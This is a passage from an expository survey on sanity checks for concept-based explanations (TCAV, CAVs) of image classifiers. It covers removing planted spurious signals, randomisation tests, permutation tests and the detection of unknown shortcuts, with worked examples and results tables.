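If a vector is the true direction of a planted signal, removing it should stop the network from relying on the signal without reducing its accuracy on clean images. Delzer and Bender describe a simple way to do this, which adds a step after the chosen layer:

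$$a'=a-\big((a-z)\cdot v\big)\,v.$$

Here $v$ is the CAV, scaled to length 1, and $z$ is the average activation of images without the signal. After this step, all images have the same position along $v$.

In the watermark example, $z$ is (3, 3). Removing the true direction turns both (1, 1) and its watermarked copy (3, 1) into (3, 1), so the watermark no longer affects the output. Removing the classifier's CAV leaves (1, 1) unchanged and turns (3, 1) into (2, 2). No linear classifier can then separate the originals from the watermarked copies, but the watermark's effect on the output grows from 2 to 3.

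Removing the true direction also distorts the output for the first original, which rises from 3 to 5, because the first unit carries information about brightness as well as the watermark. Delzer and Bender note that the method preserves accuracy on clean images only if the signal's direction is roughly perpendicular to the directions of the features the network needs.

Pahde and colleagues used another method on their medical networks, training them for ten more epochs with a penalty on the squared conceptual sensitivity so that they learned to respond less to movement along the CAV. The table gives accuracy on clean test images and on test images that all carried the planted signal.

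| Network and signal | Clean, before | Clean, after pattern-CAV | With signal, before | With signal, after classifier CAV | With signal, after pattern-CAV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16, timestamp | 82% | 80% | 28% | 36% | 69% |
| ResNet18, timestamp | 84% | 76% | 54% | 59% | 73% |
| EfficientNet-B0, timestamp | 87% | 86% | 55% | 54% | 61% |
| VGG16, brightness | 78% | 78% | 50% | 70% | 75% |
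| ResNet18, brightness | 76% | 75% | 48% | 73% | 67% |
| EfficientNet-B0, brightness | 79% | 74% | 46% | 50% | 61% |

The classifier CAVs in the table come from support vector machines. Pattern-CAVs did better in five of the six cases, most convincingly for the timestamp in VGG16. Pahde and colleagues used the same penalty strength for every CAV in that case, so the difference between 36% and 69% is probably due to the vector. Results from a saliency method also favoured the pattern-CAV, which reduced the timestamp's share of the total relevance from 62% to 26%, while the classifier CAV reduced it only to 55%.

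The correction worked less well in the other cases. In ResNet18, the pattern-CAV almost closed the accuracy gap between clean and timestamped images, but accuracy on clean images fell by 8 points, so the correction must have suppressed something useful. In EfficientNet-B0, a 25-point gap remained for the timestamp.

A remaining gap can come from redundancy as well as from an inaccurate vector. Suppose a watermark adds (4, 0) to the activations of light images and (0, 4) to those of dark ones. The average direction is (0.71, 0.71). Removing this component from (4, 0) leaves (2, −2). If the next layer replaces negative values with 0, half of the signal gets through. This happens even though the vector is the correct average, because the network has a second direction for the same concept.

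Delzer and Bender warn that further training should change only the layers after the removal step. If the earlier layers change too, the network may learn to represent the signal along a direction that the step does not remove.

A removal test can also mislead when the signal duplicates information in the rest of the image. If a network can recognise a cucumber from either the picture or the caption, removing the caption's direction from a correctly captioned image will not change the prediction, even if the vector is perfect. The test therefore needs images in which the signal and the true class conflict.

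Correction may also make little difference because the network barely relied on the concept to begin with. Some of the skin photographs contain real band-aids, and Pahde and colleagues give this explanation for the small effect of correcting for them. When they pasted band-aids onto the test images, VGG16's accuracy was 75% before correction and 79% after correction with a pattern-CAV. ResNet18's accuracy was 79% without correction and with every type of CAV.

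Delzer and Bender tested removal under harder conditions. In one of their datasets, a ResNet-18 classifies faces as smiling or not, and every photograph has a watermark of varying opacity. In one version, the watermark is bold in 98% of the smiling faces and faint in 98% of the others. There are only 800 training images, so just eight smiling faces have a faint watermark and eight unsmiling ones have a bold one. The validation set has two of each, so accuracy on either group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. This makes it nearly impossible to choose the right layer or penalty strength.

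Across five datasets, correction methods based on explanations generally did better than the alternatives. The most consistent was Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, which doesn't use a concept direction. It edits images until the network's prediction changes, has a person or a reliable model check whether the true class has changed, and adds the images whose class has not changed to the training data. Unlike CAV-based removal, it can work even if the signal and the class coincide in every training image. When removal fails on data like these, the cause could be the vector, the settings or the shortage of examples.

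### Accurate directions and inaccurate scores

Pahde and colleagues also computed TCAV scores from each image's true direction, so any error in these scores must come from something other than the CAV. In the uncorrected networks, timestamps reduced accuracy by 54 points for VGG16 and 32 points for EfficientNet-B0. Yet the TCAV score was only 0.14 from neutral for VGG16 and 0.39 for EfficientNet-B0. The scores put the two networks in the wrong order, although the choice of layer may explain part of the difference.

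The same thing happened within VGG16. After correction with a CAV from logistic regression, timestamps still reduced accuracy by 45 points, and the score was 0.07 from neutral. After correction with the pattern-CAV, timestamps reduced accuracy by only 11 points, and the score was 0.10 from neutral. The two corrections worked about equally well judging by the scores, but the pattern-CAV correction left a much smaller drop in accuracy.

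This can happen even with a correct direction, because TCAV doesn't measure the size of an effect. A timestamp that raises the melanoma output slightly in every image will score higher than one that raises it a lot in only 60% of images.

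## Randomised weights, labels and concept examples

An explanation of what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues based two tests for saliency maps on this requirement. The model randomisation test replaces the trained weights with random ones, and the data randomisation test retrains the network on shuffled labels. These tests are difficult to apply to concept scores because no score is obviously right for a network that has learned nothing.

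### The two tests on saliency maps

Adebayo and colleagues randomised all of a model's weights at once, randomised them cumulatively from the output layer down, or randomised a single layer and left the rest as trained. For a model whose output is $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, the gradient is $(w_1,w_2)$, so new weights give a new gradient explanation.

The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies guided backpropagation's maps by Grad-CAM's, failed because their maps hardly changed however much of the network Adebayo and colleagues randomised.

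The results for integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the input depended on how the maps were compared. In an Inception network, the outline of a bird was still visible after several blocks of weights had been randomised, and a rank correlation that ignored signs also found the maps similar. When signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. Both methods multiply gradients by pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map whatever the network's weights are.

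For the data randomisation test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the training labels and trained each network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels correctly. The network could do this only by memorising the labels, and on new images it was no better than guessing. They then compared its maps with those of a normally trained network for the same images. The gradient, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially. Guided backpropagation still marked most of a handwritten digit as relevant, and the integrated gradients map changed signs but kept the digit's shape.

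*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports the explanation that the digit's shape comes from multiplying by the input. For models trained on random labels, the versions of integrated gradients that include this multiplication still showed the digit, while the versions without it produced maps that looked random.

### What should happen to a concept score

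Randomisation should affect a CAV's accuracy, which measures encoding, differently from the TCAV score, which is meant to measure reliance.

Suppose an experimenter computes both the CAV's accuracy and the concept's score at a middle layer, then randomises the weights from the output downwards. As long as all the random weights are above that layer, its activations stay the same, so the CAV and its accuracy must also stay the same and only the score can change. When the randomisation reaches the layer itself, the experimenter has to fit a new CAV. Its accuracy will probably fall, but not necessarily to chance, because a random layer still passes on information about simple properties such as colour. The accuracy in the random network therefore shows how much of the CAV's accuracy in the trained network required no training, and a high value doesn't mean the method is faulty.

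Training a network on shuffled labels may not reduce the CAV's accuracy, because the network has to tell images apart to memorise their labels, and colours and textures help it do so.

A network with random weights need not have a TCAV score of 0.5, or any other particular value, because its output still depends on its input. Repainting a red bar green, for example, will move the output in some arbitrary direction. We can require only that, across many random networks, the scores are not biased towards the trained network's answer.

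At a layer followed only by a linear output, every single score is 0 or 1, as it was for the pairs of models. In this invented example the CAV is (0.8, 0.6), and only the output weights change:

| Output weights | Sensitivity | TCAV score |
|---|---|---|
| Trained: (5, 1) | 4.6 | 1 |
| Random: (4, −3) | 1.4 | 1 |
| Random: (−4, 2) | −2.0 | 0 |
| Random: (1, −5) | −2.2 | 0 |
| Random: (−2, 5) | 1.4 | 1 |

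Two of the four random networks match the trained network's score by chance. Testing only the network with weights (4, −3) would suggest that TCAV ignores the weights, while testing only the one with weights (−4, 2) would suggest that it is very sensitive to them. One random network isn't enough to justify either conclusion, so the test needs many.

Testing many random networks reveals the problem but does not solve it. If half of all random networks score 1, a trained network's score of 1 is unremarkable, however many seeds are added. Comparing several concepts at once helps more. If the CAVs of ten concepts are perpendicular to each other, a random output layer has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching all ten trained scores. Another option is to compare magnitudes. In a layer with 512 units, the cosine between a CAV and a random weight vector is typically about 0.04, so a trained network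 with a cosine of 0.5 would stand out.

TCAV's significance test doesn't filter out the lucky scores. Suppose someone fits 500 CAVs for a concept, each with a new batch of random images, and any two of them have a cosine similarity of $\rho$. If the CAVs scatter evenly around their average direction and the output weights are random, the expected mean score is approximately

$$\Phi\!\left(z\sqrt{\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}}\right),$$

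where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal curve and $z$ is a standard normal number that differs from one random network to the next. With 500 scores of 0 or 1, any mean more than 0.044 away from 0.5 is significant at the 5% level. With $\rho=0.5$, this happens in about 91% of random networks, and with $\rho=0.9$ in about 97%. A concept can therefore be "significant" in nearly every network whose output layer has learned nothing.

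### Randomisation tests of concept vectors

No published study seems to have examined TCAV scores in networks with random weights, so TCAV has not passed the model randomisation test. The calculation above gives no reason to assume that it would.

*CRAFT* (2022) comes closest. It introduces a method that extracts concepts from a network's activations, so the user doesn't have to supply examples, and tests it on a ResNet-50v2 with random weights. For the class "chain saw", the three most relevant concepts in the random network were mainly based on colour and looked very different from those in a trained network, which *CRAFT* counts as a pass. However, this check only compares the extracted concepts by eye and does not test whether the method rates their importance correctly.

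Graziani, Müller and Andrearczyk (2019), in *Interpreting Intentionally Flawed Models with Linear Probes*, randomised weights and labels but tested only whether networks encode concepts. They fitted vectors that predict a quantity, such as the share of blue pixels in an image, instead of a yes-or-no label. Their main network was an Inception-v3 trained to classify 47 kinds of texture, and they examined 11 colour concepts and six statistical measures of texture.

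For nine of the 17 concepts, including green and blue, the vectors worked about as well in a network trained entirely on random labels as in a normal one. White was also easy to predict in both. For the other seven, including orange, red and contrast, they worked markedly worse in the network with random labels. The table gives the mean squared prediction error on new images for two colours and two texture measures:

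| Network | Cyan | Orange | Energy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal labels | 0.070 | 0.21 | 0.030 | 0.08 |
| Random labels | 0.032 | 0.29 | 0.017 | 0.10 |
| Random weights | 200,000 | 700,000 | 2,000,000 | 800,000 |

The errors for random weights are too large to be a sensible measure of encoding. Always predicting the average share of cyan pixels would give an error of at most 1, so the regression itself must have failed. Graziani and colleagues take the large errors as evidence that training makes the concepts easier to predict. That may be true, but we can't tell from these errors how much easier they become.

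Their results for labels are more useful. In a network with six hidden layers that classified handwritten digits, they found that label noise had no effect on how well the first layer encoded a digit's area, but had an increasing effect in deeper layers. Anyone who tests TCAV with shuffled labels should therefore expect CAV accuracy to persist in early layers, which is not evidence against the method.

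Rahman and colleagues ran something close to a data randomisation test on TCAV scores in 2026. They trained a skin-image classifier on shuffled melanoma labels and measured the difference between each concept's mean TCAV score and the mean score of random CAVs. Before the first run, they had specified that the largest difference in this classifier should be less than 0.25 times the typical largest difference in real melanoma classifiers. The ratio was 0.834 with their own version of TCAV and 0.889 with the Captum library. TCAV scores therefore made concepts appear nearly as important to a classifier trained on shuffled labels as to a real one.

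Their own version had a ratio of 0.65 in the middle layers and 0.90 in the last layers. Scores in the last layers of their convolutional networks can only be 0 or 1, so they can't shrink just because the output has learned nothing. The lower ratio in the middle layers is still well over the limit, which suggests linearity is only part of the problem.

However, Rahman and colleagues ran TCAV on only one classifier trained on shuffled labels, and unlike Adebayo and colleagues' networks, that classifier probably did not memorise them. They stopped training when performance on the validation images, whose labels they had also shuffled, no longer improved. The classifier's raw outputs had a standard deviation of 0.12 on real test images, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the melanoma classifiers. It also started from weights trained on ordinary photographs, so it could encode visual concepts even if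 its output made little use of them.

The small outputs also made Rahman and colleagues' own audit look better than it was. The audit edits a concept with an image generator and measures the change in the output. Its ratio was 0.023, far below the limit, but rose to 0.47 when they divided each classifier's effects by the spread of its outputs, so the audit would have failed as well. Comparing raw magnitudes can produce a false pass if the randomised network has smaller outputs than the trained one.

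They then trained 17 more classifiers on shuffled labels and used all 18 as a baseline for the audit, though not for TCAV. The pigmentation edit had the largest effect in 11 of the 18. There were at least four edits, so chance alone would put it first in about four or five. This edit probably changes the images more than the others do. If the highest-ranked concept were always taken as the right one, four of the 18 would have counted as pigmentation detectors.

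Against this baseline, the real melanoma classifiers still responded unusually strongly to pigmentation. Their mean effect was 1.01 standard deviations of the output, compared with a 95th percentile of 0.88 for shuffled labels. However, with only 18 baseline networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/19, or about 0.053, so the result cannot reach significance at the usual 0.05 level.

Shuffled labels can also produce scores that look reliable. *Reliable interpretability of biology-inspired deep neural networks* tests P-NET, a network whose nodes correspond to named biological entities. After training on shuffled labels, P-NET predicted no better than chance, but its node importance scores were reproducible across copies trained with different seeds. Since the labels contained no information, the scores must have reflected the structure of the network or its inputs. P-NET doesn't use concept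 vectors, but the result shows why agreement between seeds shouldn't be taken as evidence that a concept score is right.

### Probes and sparse autoencoders on random networks

Studies of what networks encode provide more evidence on random weights. *A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (2026) compares pretrained encoders of brain recordings with encoders of the same architecture that have random weights. On one dataset, a simple classifier had an area under the ROC curve of 0.793 with the pretrained encoder and 0.691 with the random one, where guessing gives 0.5. About two thirds of the improvement over guessing therefore required no pretraining. On another dataset, the classifier did better with the random encoder (0.667) than with the pretrained one (0.570).

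A CAV is also a simple classifier on top of activations, so its accuracy needs the same baseline. Detecting stripes with 90% accuracy in a trained network is much more impressive if a random network gives 55% than if it gives 85%.

Similar problems affect sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few features from a large learned set. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a concept. To test this, they have a language model describe each feature from text that activates it, then check whether the description helps to identify further examples.

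In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In many settings, features from the random and trained models got similar scores for how easily they could be described. But the scores fell to near chance when the researchers gave each token a new random embedding every time it occurred, so the test could detect a complete lack of structure.

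However, features in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider variety of word fragments, while many features in random models responded to only one or a few. These narrow features are easy to describe, and they may accurately reflect what a random network does, since it passes on the identity of each fragment without learning anything about it. The autoencoder may therefore be working properly, but it would be a mistake to take a high score as a sign that the model had learned the concept.

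The problem is worse for some models than others. The gap in scores between trained and random models was larger for the smallest Pythia model than for the largest. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work in which the scores clearly separated trained single-layer networks from random ones.

### Shuffling the concept examples

Concept-label permutation leaves the trained network unchanged. The experimenter shuffles which images are labelled as striped, fits a new vector to the shuffled examples and computes that vector's score. Repeating this many times shows what scores meaningless vectors get in the same network.

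Pfau and colleagues used this comparison in place of TCAV's t-test in 2021. If $S_C$ is the RCAV score of the real concept, centred on 0, and $S_n$ is the score of the $n$th shuffled vector out of $N$, the p-value is

$$p=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big(|S_n|\ge |S_C|\big),$$

which is the share of meaningless vectors that score at least as far from neutral as the real one. With 500 shuffles, a concept that only five shuffled vectors match has a p-value of 0.01. They then apply a Bonferroni correction for the number of tests.

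The test for false positives used two negative controls for GoogLeNet, an image classifier: colours for the class "apron" and textures for the class "great white shark". TCAV with its t-test reported a significant effect in 100% of cases for both controls, with or without the correction. RCAV with the permutation test reported one in 5% of cases for colour and 13% for texture before the correction, and in 0% for both after it.

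The comparison between 100% and 0% combines a change of test with a change of score. Pfau and colleagues separated the two for the shark, using uncorrected p-values:

| Score | t-test | Random vectors as the comparison | Shuffled concept labels as the comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | 100% | 80% | 60% |
| RCAV | 93% | 40% | 13% |

Most of RCAV's improvement comes from the permutation test, since its score with a t-test still gave 93%. But the permutation test alone was not enough for TCAV, which remained at 60%. Random vectors were a worse comparison than shuffled labels, probably because vectors fitted to real activations vary in ways that uniformly random directions do not.

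The experiment is also small. Every figure for the shark fits a count out of 15, which would be three textures in each of five layers. In that case, 13% would be two false positives and 0% would be none. Even if the 15 tests were independent, finding no false positives would be compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 18%.

Nobody verified that the controls were irrelevant. Pfau and colleagues chose them because they seemed unrelated, and say that they don't know the ground truth. A great white shark has no stripes or zigzags, so a network could well treat such patterns as evidence against that class. A network could also associate aprons with certain colours. If so, some of TCAV's "false" positives were true, and some of RCAV's negatives were wrong. Recolouring a few hundred pictures of aprons and measuring the change in the output would have largely settled the question.

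Pfau and colleagues suggest an untrained network as an alternative control with a known answer, but they did not run this test. They worry that CAVs would be less accurate in such a network, so a low false positive rate there might not carry over to trained networks. Another problem is that an untrained network's output still depends on colour or texture, as the repainted bar showed.

A stricter test can also miss real effects, and the permutation test always does near the output. When the rest of the network is linear, the shuffled vectors have centred scores of 0.5 or −0.5, just like the real one, so they all match it and the p-value is 1. No concept can be significant at such a layer, even the one that determines the class, and this is the only reason the false positive rate there would be 0%.

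In earlier layers, a significant result shows that the concept's score is unusual for a meaningless direction, not that the network relies on the concept. Schrouff and colleagues also used shuffled concept labels in the test where TCAV gave false positives for colour in the bar-orientation network. Shuffling mixes red and green bars in both sets, which removes colour from the vector. The real colour vector can therefore differ consistently from the shuffled ones simply because the layer encodes colour.

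### Noise that passes and faithful maps that fail

Critics of the model randomisation test object that explanations can change, or stay the same, for the wrong reasons. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, began with a conflict between two tests. Guided backpropagation did poorly when they randomised weights. But when they blurred the image regions that each method rated highest and measured how the prediction changed, it clearly outperformed the gradient and integrated gradients. (Blurring has its own bias. A mere edge detector might do well on this test, since losing edges harms most image classifiers.)

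One reason for the conflict is that noisy maps have an advantage under randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues measured the similarity of two maps partly with SSIM, an index that equals 1 for identical images. For small patches $A$ and $B$ of the two maps, one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB}+C_2}{\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2+C_2},$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C_2$ is a small constant. If both maps are independent noise, the covariance is about zero, so the factor is close to zero as well. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect result. Gradients in deep networks are themselves noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be noise.

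The other reason is that a faithful map should sometimes stay similar after randomisation. If the lower layers of a network don't respond to a patch of grass, the upper layers can't respond to it either, whatever their weights. The grass should therefore be dark in the map both before and after the upper layers are randomised. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry activations past a layer unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised one such layer in a ResNet-34, the outputs for the 1,000 classes remained correlated with the original ones. The explanation hardly changed, which was correct because the network itself had hardly changed.

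Strong activations also tend to remain influential. Binder and colleagues consider a neuron with random weights and two groups of inputs. If the groups are equally large, one is at least 10 times as strong as the other, and the strong group's total contribution is positive, the weak group has about a 3% chance of contributing more. A map that highlights the regions with strong activations will therefore look similar for most random draws of the upper weights.

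Binder and colleagues accept that explanations should depend on a model's weights. They recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect, not to rank the methods that pass. They also suggest comparing maps only where the unrandomised layers respond to the input, and leaving out the part of the explanation that comes through skip connections. Both refinements are hard to define in general, and the second depends on the architecture.

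*A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2024) proposed two more practical repairs. Both start randomising at the input instead of the output, or randomise the whole network, so that no trained lower layers can preserve the original pattern.

Their Smooth MPRT (for Model Parameter Randomisation Test) averages the maps from 50 slightly altered copies of each image before comparing maps, which removes some of the noise. Gradient-based methods did worse on this test, as expected from Binder and colleagues' argument. But the largest gap between methods, measured by SSIM, fell only from about 0.38 to 0.34 for VGG-16 and from 0.50 to 0.46 for ResNet-18. Either noise accounts for a small part of the differences between methods, or averaging 50 copies removes only a small part of the noise.

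Efficient MPRT does away with the comparison of maps. It measures how complex a map is before and after full randomisation, using the entropy $\xi$ of a histogram of its values, and calculates the relative increase:

$$\frac{\xi(\hat e)-\xi(e)}{\xi(e)},$$

where $e$ is the original map and $\hat e$ is the map for the random network. Suppose the histogram has four bins, which hold 70%, 10%, 10% and 10% of the values before randomisation and 25% each afterwards. The entropy rises from 0.94 to 1.39, so the score is 0.47. A method that draws evenly spread noise has an entropy of 1.39 both times and scores 0, so it no longer gets a good result. Across the datasets and networks that Hedström and colleagues tested, no method was consistently the best, and none of the maps became as complex as pure noise.

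Noise can make a concept method seem to pass a randomisation check. If a TCAV score jumps between 0 and 1 whenever someone fits a new CAV, it will often jump after randomisation too. The score therefore has to change more after randomisation than it does when someone refits the CAV in the same trained network. Skip connections matter as much as they do for saliency maps, because a concept score should stay the same if the outputs do. The argument about strong activations matters less, because a TCAV score depends only on whether an influence is positive or negative. Random weights may preserve which activations have the most influence, but they don't preserve its sign.

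Efficient MPRT is harder to adapt because a single score has no histogram. One could instead measure the complexity of a whole set of concepts, but that complexity might well fall after randomisation. The random network in *CRAFT* produced concepts based mainly on colour, and many of the features that Heap and colleagues found in random language models responded to a single word fragment.

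## Planted signals that the user of the explanation does not know about

TCAV scores only the concepts that a user supplies, and in the tests described so far the experimenters always supplied the concept they had planted. An engineer inspecting a hospital's model who does not think to collect pictures of hospital tags will get no TCAV score for them. Odd scores for other concepts could still make her suspicious. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether this is likely.

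### A tag, a stripe and a blur

The networks sorted X-rays of hands into five age groups, X-rays of knees into five grades of arthritis, and photographs of dogs into ten breeds. In each training set, only one class had a signal added to its images. For the hand X-rays, this was the pre-puberty class. The signal was a hospital tag reading "MGH", a pattern of vertical stripes or a blur of the background. The tag and the stripes are easy to see, while the paper counts the blur as non-visible.

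Since a network may ignore a planted signal, Adebayo and colleagues measured reliance with a spurious score. They took images without the signal that the network did not already assign to the chosen class, added the signal, and calculated how many moved into that class. If $f(x)$ is the predicted class for image $x$, and $x^{+c}$ is the same image with signal $c$ added, the score for class $j$ is

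$$\mathrm{SC}_{c,j}(f)=P\big(f(x^{+c})=j \;\big|\; f(x)\neq j\big).$$

Suppose a network sees 200 hand X-rays without tags and classifies 40 of them as pre-puberty. The spurious score is the fraction of the other 160 that move into the pre-puberty class when the tag is added. If 144 move, the score is 144/160, or 0.90. Adebayo and colleagues called a network spurious if its score was above 0.85 for one of the signals, as it is here. They called a network normal if its score was below 0.1 for all classes and all three signals. If the tag moved only 8 of the 160 images, the score would be 0.05, which is below that limit.

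A network with a score of 0.5 counts as neither spurious nor normal, so the experiment can't show whether a method would detect moderate reliance. The score also counts only changed predictions, as the test with wrong captions did. If a tag always raised the pre-puberty output but rarely by enough to change the prediction, the network would count as normal.

### Three measures of detection

Adebayo and colleagues defined three measures, each of which compares two explanations:

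| Measure | Explanation under test | Compared with | Desired similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal | Spurious model, images with the signal | The correct explanation, which gives importance only to the signal | High |
| Cause for concern | Spurious model, images without the signal | Normal model, images without the signal | Low |
| False alarm | Normal model, images with the signal | Spurious model, images with the signal | Low |

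The cause-for-concern measure covers the case where an engineer doesn't know about the tag and has only untagged images to inspect. If the explanations look just like those of a sound model, she will see no sign of a problem.

For saliency maps, the similarity measure is the SSIM index. For TCAV, Adebayo and colleagues used a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If the gap was significant at the 5% level, they treated the two concept rankings as different.

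They ran TCAV on the hands and the dogs. The hand concepts were six regions that radiologists inspect to judge a child's age: three sets of finger joints, the two forearm bones and the wrist. A radiologist annotated 325 example images for each concept. The dog concepts included floppy ears, erect ears, head type and colour.

### What TCAV detected

When Adebayo and colleagues tested for the signals directly, TCAV detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. The blur result is a false negative, because the spurious score had already shown that those networks relied on the blur.

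The scores for ordinary concepts alone showed no significant difference between spurious and normal models for any of the three signals. An engineer who tested the wrist and finger joints would have had no reason to suspect a tag. Her task is also harder than the test, because she has no normal model to compare with.

TCAV gave fewer false alarms than saliency maps did. Normal networks did not use the tag, but their saliency maps for tagged images still had similarity scores of 0.41 to 0.81 with a map that highlighted only the tag. TCAV did not indicate that these networks relied on the planted signals.

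The TCAV test results are hard to reconcile with the paper's definitions. The known-signal measure compares a spurious model's explanation with the correct one, so a significant difference should mean that TCAV was wrong. The paper treats it as successful detection, which makes sense only if the test compared the spurious model with something else, such as a normal model. For false alarms, the paper reports no significant difference and concludes that TCAV is less prone to them, but by its own definition this result would mean that normal and spurious models look alike. The plotted TCAV scores are therefore better evidence than the tests.

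Finding no difference in the ordinary concepts is also weaker evidence than it may seem, because a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test ignores which concept has which score. If the wrist scored 0.9 and a forearm bone 0.2 in one model, and the scores were swapped in another, the test would find no difference. The test also needs plenty of data. If each distribution consisted of only six scores, one per region of the hand, the result would be significant only if some threshold separated the two models' scores with at most one exception, so the test would miss smaller changes.

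### The study with 200 participants

Adebayo and colleagues tested whether explanations help people reject a faulty model. They asked 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to assess a dog-breed classifier. One group knew that there might be spurious signals, and the other did not. Participants saw SmoothGrad maps, TCAV scores, the training images with the most influence on a prediction, or only the model's predictions. They rated how likely they were to recommend the model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table gives the median ratings.

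| Explanation | Normal model, uninformed | Normal model, informed | Spurious model, uninformed | Spurious model, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |

Among informed participants, only those who saw TCAV scores rejected the spurious model. Their median was 2, compared with 4 for those who saw only predictions. Uninformed participants did not conclusively reject the model with any method.

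Explanations made the uninformed participants more hesitant. Their median rating for the spurious model was 3 with each of the three methods and 4 without an explanation, and Adebayo and colleagues mark these differences as significant. The lower rating probably means little for the influential training images, since the normal model's median was also 3. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the spurious model got a lower median than the normal one. But 3 is the middle of the scale, and a hospital could easily use a model that its reviewers felt neutral about.

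Informed TCAV users gave the spurious model a median rating one point lower than the normal one, but so did uninformed TCAV users. Knowing about possible signals lowered the median for each model by one point. Judging by the medians, it made people stricter but no better at telling the models apart. However, medians on a five-point scale are coarse and could hide an improvement.

### Explainer Divergence Scores

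Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations may contain information about an unknown signal even if people can't see it. They replaced the human user with a classifier that receives an explanation and predicts whether it came from a spurious or a normal model.

They used two datasets of simple computer-generated shapes, dSprites and 3dshapes, and planted a small square, a vertical stripe or noise over the whole image. For each signal, they trained 100 spurious and 100 normal networks. They trained the classifier on explanations of 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations of the other 30 of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, so 50% means that it did no better than guessing.

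The idea comes from information theory. With equal numbers of explanations from spurious and normal models, the average loss of an ideal classifier, measured in bits, is

$$\ell = 1-D_{\mathrm{JS}},$$

where $D_{\mathrm{JS}}$ is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets of explanations. It is 0 if the sets have the same distribution and 1 if they don't overlap at all. Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead of the loss because their classifiers were often too far from ideal for the formula to hold.

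| Explanation | dSprites: square | dSprites: stripe | dSprites: noise | 3dshapes: square | 3dshapes: stripe | 3dshapes: noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 79.9% | 83.1% | 71.7% | 100% | 99.6% | 98.7% |
| Influential training images | 88.7% | 88.1% | 79.5% | 67.5% | 86.7% | 70.3% |
| Concept extraction | 71.5% | 70.7% | 74.4% | 59.5% | 72.0% | 56.9% |

Overall accuracy was above 50% in every case, but concept extraction usually did worst. It did better on images that contained the signal. On images without the signal, its accuracy was between 53% and 65%, and the lowest figure could be chance, given a margin of error of up to 4 points.

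These concept results provide little evidence about TCAV. Cardozo and colleagues used CME, which uses a network's activations to predict which concepts an image contains. CME therefore measures which concepts the network encodes, not which ones it relies on. The concepts also seem to have included the planted signal, which a user who did not know about it would not have thought to add.

A more general objection is that the classifier was trained on 70 networks with exactly the shortcut it was supposed to detect and 70 without it, whereas an engineer with one model has no such examples. The scores show that the information exists, but not that someone could find it without knowing what to look for. A test closer to the engineer's situation would train the classifier on networks that rely on a square and test it on networks that rely on a stripe.

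Cardozo and colleagues' criticism of the earlier measures is more convincing. They invented an ideal saliency method, which always highlights the right region, and another that produces pure noise. The known-signal measure was 1.000 for the ideal method and 0.965 for noise, and the cause-for-concern measure was 0.991 for the ideal method and 0.996 for noise. The Explainer Divergence Score clearly separated the two, at 82.3% for the ideal method and 51.2% for noise.

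Independent noise normally has an SSIM near zero, but the index includes constants that push it towards 1 when the values in both maps vary very little. The noise maps were probably so similar because the noise was too faint for the scale used in the index. A similarity is also hard to interpret without a baseline. For the gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients, Adebayo and colleagues' cause-for-concern values for the tag were only 0.32 to 0.42, which is fairly weak similarity by their own rule of thumb. The maps of spurious and normal models evidently differed, even on images without a tag. To tell whether the tag caused this difference, one would need to know how much the maps of two normal models differ.

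### Concepts that nobody has to guess

If users don't think of the right concept, a program could propose concepts for them. ACE, an early method of this kind, cuts images into segments, groups similar segments and runs TCAV on each group. It can't score the tag, for example, unless the segmentation step separates it from the hand. Adebayo and colleagues checked whether that step would isolate their signals. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

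Later methods look for patterns in the network's activations or explanations instead. In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) planted four signals in medical data: a black circle like a microscope's field of view in skin photographs, a timestamp in images of the digestive tract, extra brightness in chest X-rays, and static in one channel of heart recordings. They then grouped images with similar explanations, or neurons that the network used in similar ways, and looked for unusual groups.

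Pahde and colleagues found every signal, but not with every method. The extra brightness was hard to see in the map of neurons but easy to find by grouping explanations. Signals that dominated a network's predictions, such as the timestamp and the static, did not always stand out as unusual. The brightness result is encouraging because a change in brightness, like the blur, has no outline for a segmentation program to cut out. However, the researchers knew what they had planted when they inspected the groups. They also point out that an unusual group may reflect valid reasoning that the network rarely needs, so an expert still has to judge each one.

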